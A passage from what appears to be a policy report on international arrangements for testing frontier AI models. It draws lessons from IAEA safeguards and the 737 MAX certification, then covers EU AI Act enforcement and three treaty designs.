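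Iraq was a more serious failure because it had joined the treaty. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. The system the board approved in 1971 let inspectors visit only the plants a government declared, and normally only agreed points inside them. West Germany, Japan and others had insisted on these limits to prevent industrial espionage, and they lasted twenty years. A treaty that covered only the models a developer chose to declare would have the same weakness.

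*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that when the IAEA finds a breach, it can only report it to its members and the UN Security Council. The agency's basic method is also hard to apply to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and count. Belfield stresses that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and widened over decades. This is a good reason to start small, but AI governance would have to widen much faster.

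### Aviation after the 737 MAX

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, which adopts minimum safety standards for almost every country. A member must recognise another's airworthiness certificate if it meets those standards. Approving a new design takes far more work, so the main authorities also have bilateral agreements that let them rely on each other's checks. The agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in 2011.

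In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, having delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. The FAA's European counterpart, EASA, accepted much of this work. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

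China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU the next day and the United States the day after that. EASA then did its own review of the redesigned aircraft, including flight controls that it would previously have left to the FAA. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020 and EASA ten weeks later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

The convention and the bilateral agreement both remained in force. Europe relied less on American findings, which it had the staff and the legal right to do. An AI institute that stops testing once it accepts a partner's results would lose the staff it needs to check those results after an accident.

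### Domestic law as a third route

A government with a large market can also impose testing duties through its own law, without any other government's consent. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not name any protocols.

Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). Singapore's first mathematics score in the Network's pilot would have failed the internal validity requirement because the software misread some of the answers.

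Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what a likely attacker could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They must use qualified independent evaluators and give them deep access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. According to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts. Companies may well use the second exception, because very few evaluators can test a frontier model.

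A method that the Network agrees on can become a legal duty in Europe in four steps:

1. The members publish the method, as they did with their best-practice document in July 2026.
2. Institutes and developers use it, which makes it evidence of the state of the art. The AI Office can then ask a company whether it followed the method or something equally good.
3. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and they write the method into it.
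4. A company that follows the published standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the Commission treats it as complying with the duties the standard covers. A company that follows neither the standard nor an approved code has to show that its own approach is adequate.

This would not require a vote in Washington or Singapore, although it would affect American and Singaporean developers selling in Europe. The third step is likely to be slow. When the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, it tied the new dates to whether standards were ready.

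The Network's members could agree easily on a voluntary document because little depended on it. But if the text has legal effect and can lead to a fine for an American company, American officials have a reason to keep it vague. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

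### Enforcement in late 2026

Since August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine providers. It can open a structured dialogue with a provider first. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) thinks this could become a powerful tool if the AI Office uses it early and transparently. The Commission imposes the fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement that 27 national regulators have produced in data protection.

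Companies have some incentive to sign the Code, because the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other companies more questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers, but cautiously. Mätzler reports that its first requests for information, in August, included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the most capable models, and that it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the rules' first real test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

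A fine could take years, because draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose one, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The prospect of a fine may still influence a company's next model, but it cannot protect anyone from the current one. The AI Office is also short of staff. It had 145 employees in July, and the Commission has proposed adding 38, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

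### AISI's plan for best practice

Britain has so far avoided imposing duties on developers. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out a plan to work with developers and other governments on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The plan followed a promise the prime minister made at the United Nations in September. AISI argues that progress has outpaced some risk management practices and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, so the plan covers more than tests of finished models. AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

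AISI's advice could become binding in the EU if European standard-writers adopt it. A British developer would then have to follow it to sell in France but could still ignore it at home. But AISI has competitors, and a company that can choose among standards will be tempted to choose the easiest. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists calls for an American-led standards body, a G7 project under Japan, American testing with a classified benchmarking process, and a UN panel.

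### Three designs for AI testing

The table sets out the order of steps in three ways of combining bilateral agreements, the Network and a treaty.

| Step | Treaty recognising accredited institutes | Short treaty with Network methods | Bilateral deals with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Network extends its guidance to agents and turns it into audit criteria | A few governments draft articles on access, incidents and secrecy | Two governments sign a deal on a standard text |
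| 2 | Institutes audit one another | They sign and apply the text provisionally | Each signs the same text with other partners |
| 3 | Governments negotiate a duty to accept accredited institutes' findings | The treaty takes effect after three or four ratifications | The trigger occurs, and all the partners must open treaty talks within 90 days |
| 4 | Members ratify and pass secrecy laws | The Network updates the methods, unless a third of the parties object | The treaty replaces the deals, which stay in force until then |

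**A treaty recognising accredited institutes.** Audits have to come before members promise to recognise the institutes, unlike in the 1998 medicines agreement. The institutes would first have to agree on the criteria, then governments and legislatures would have to agree on the treaty, and finally an accreditation committee would have to approve each institute. Members should accept only factual findings, and should be able to suspend recognition for one kind of test, as Europe in effect did for flight controls.

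The American centre is the most likely reason this design would fail, because it might not pass an independence test. Members could weaken the test, which would make accreditation worth less, or exclude the centre, which is closer than any other institute to most of the leading developers. They could compromise by accepting the centre's tests only for foreign models, where it has no national company to protect. It might still have a reason to make a rival look dangerous, so members should be able to see its logs.

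Accreditation also does not give an institute access to models, so the treaty would have to oblige members to give their institutes legal powers.

A short treaty could cover access and incidents. Partners would receive a model a fixed number of days before release, and the home government could examine it first. Members would warn each other of serious incidents, protect what they received and give six months' notice before leaving. The Network would write the test methods.

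The developers' home governments have to agree, which in practice means the United States. A president could join through an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor could leave just as easily. Uuk reports that Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for countries to align their testing, so at least one large American company might support such a treaty.

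The most likely failure is that the United States stays out, or joins with a national security exception wide enough to cover another hold like the one in September 2026. The remaining members would then have promised each other access to very few frontier models. Making the access articles optional would limit the damage. China and the United States could then accept the less demanding duty to warn of incidents without opening their models to each other.

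The Network could also make a treaty less likely by giving governments enough of what they want without one. Suppose a government values full cooperation at 10, but would have to give up 7 in money, secrecy and freedom of action to join the treaty. Without the Network, it gains 3 overall by joining, so it joins. If the Network alone gives it a benefit of 4 with no losses, it does better by staying out of the treaty, although the treaty would offer far more cooperation. Joining becomes the better choice only if the Network's work reduces the loss from 7 to below 6, for example by settling the methods before treaty talks begin.

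These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a network can either make a treaty easier to reach or replace it. The IAEA's early safeguards made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to negotiate because negotiators already had a tested system. The AI Network gives the United States common methods and influence over them without requiring it to share any models, so it has the least reason to want more. The Network could keep its published methods public but share its secret test questions and confidential reports only with members that accept the treaty. This would make joining the treaty more valuable, but it could also drive away members that are useful now.

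Bilateral deals with a trigger would each state that a common body, once it exists, takes over the testing, as the IAEA's statute allowed. This design is closest to the nuclear sequence and requires the least at the start, since only two governments have to agree. Governments should use the same core text with every partner, because different texts would have to be reconciled later. Negotiators should also settle which terms survive if a deal expires. The record of a 1965 hearing, the US Congress's *International Agreements for Cooperation*, includes notes that Brazil and the United States exchanged over the safeguards in an agreement that had already lapsed.

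A trigger should be a fact that nobody can dispute, such as a date or the signing of the fifteenth bilateral agreement, since six countries need fifteen agreements to link every pair. A serious incident would create more political pressure, but governments would argue about whether it was serious enough to count.

The most likely failure is that the talks open but produce no treaty, because a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige governments to agree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, yet Fischer describes progress stopping by the end of the 1990s. A government with frontier developers can also get better terms by negotiating with partners one at a time than with all of them together. The bilateral agreements could expire two years after the trigger if no treaty has replaced them. A similar deadline worked for the 2017 medicines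 annex, but here expiry would most hurt the countries without frontier models, so the United States could wait.

A better safeguard is a most-favoured-nation clause, which trade agreements have long used. If the United States gave Japan ten days' access before release, Britain and Canada would automatically get ten days too. That would remove much of the advantage the United States gets from dealing with partners separately, and one of its reasons to resist a treaty. American negotiators would therefore probably accept the clause only for methods and incident warnings, and bargain over access country by country.
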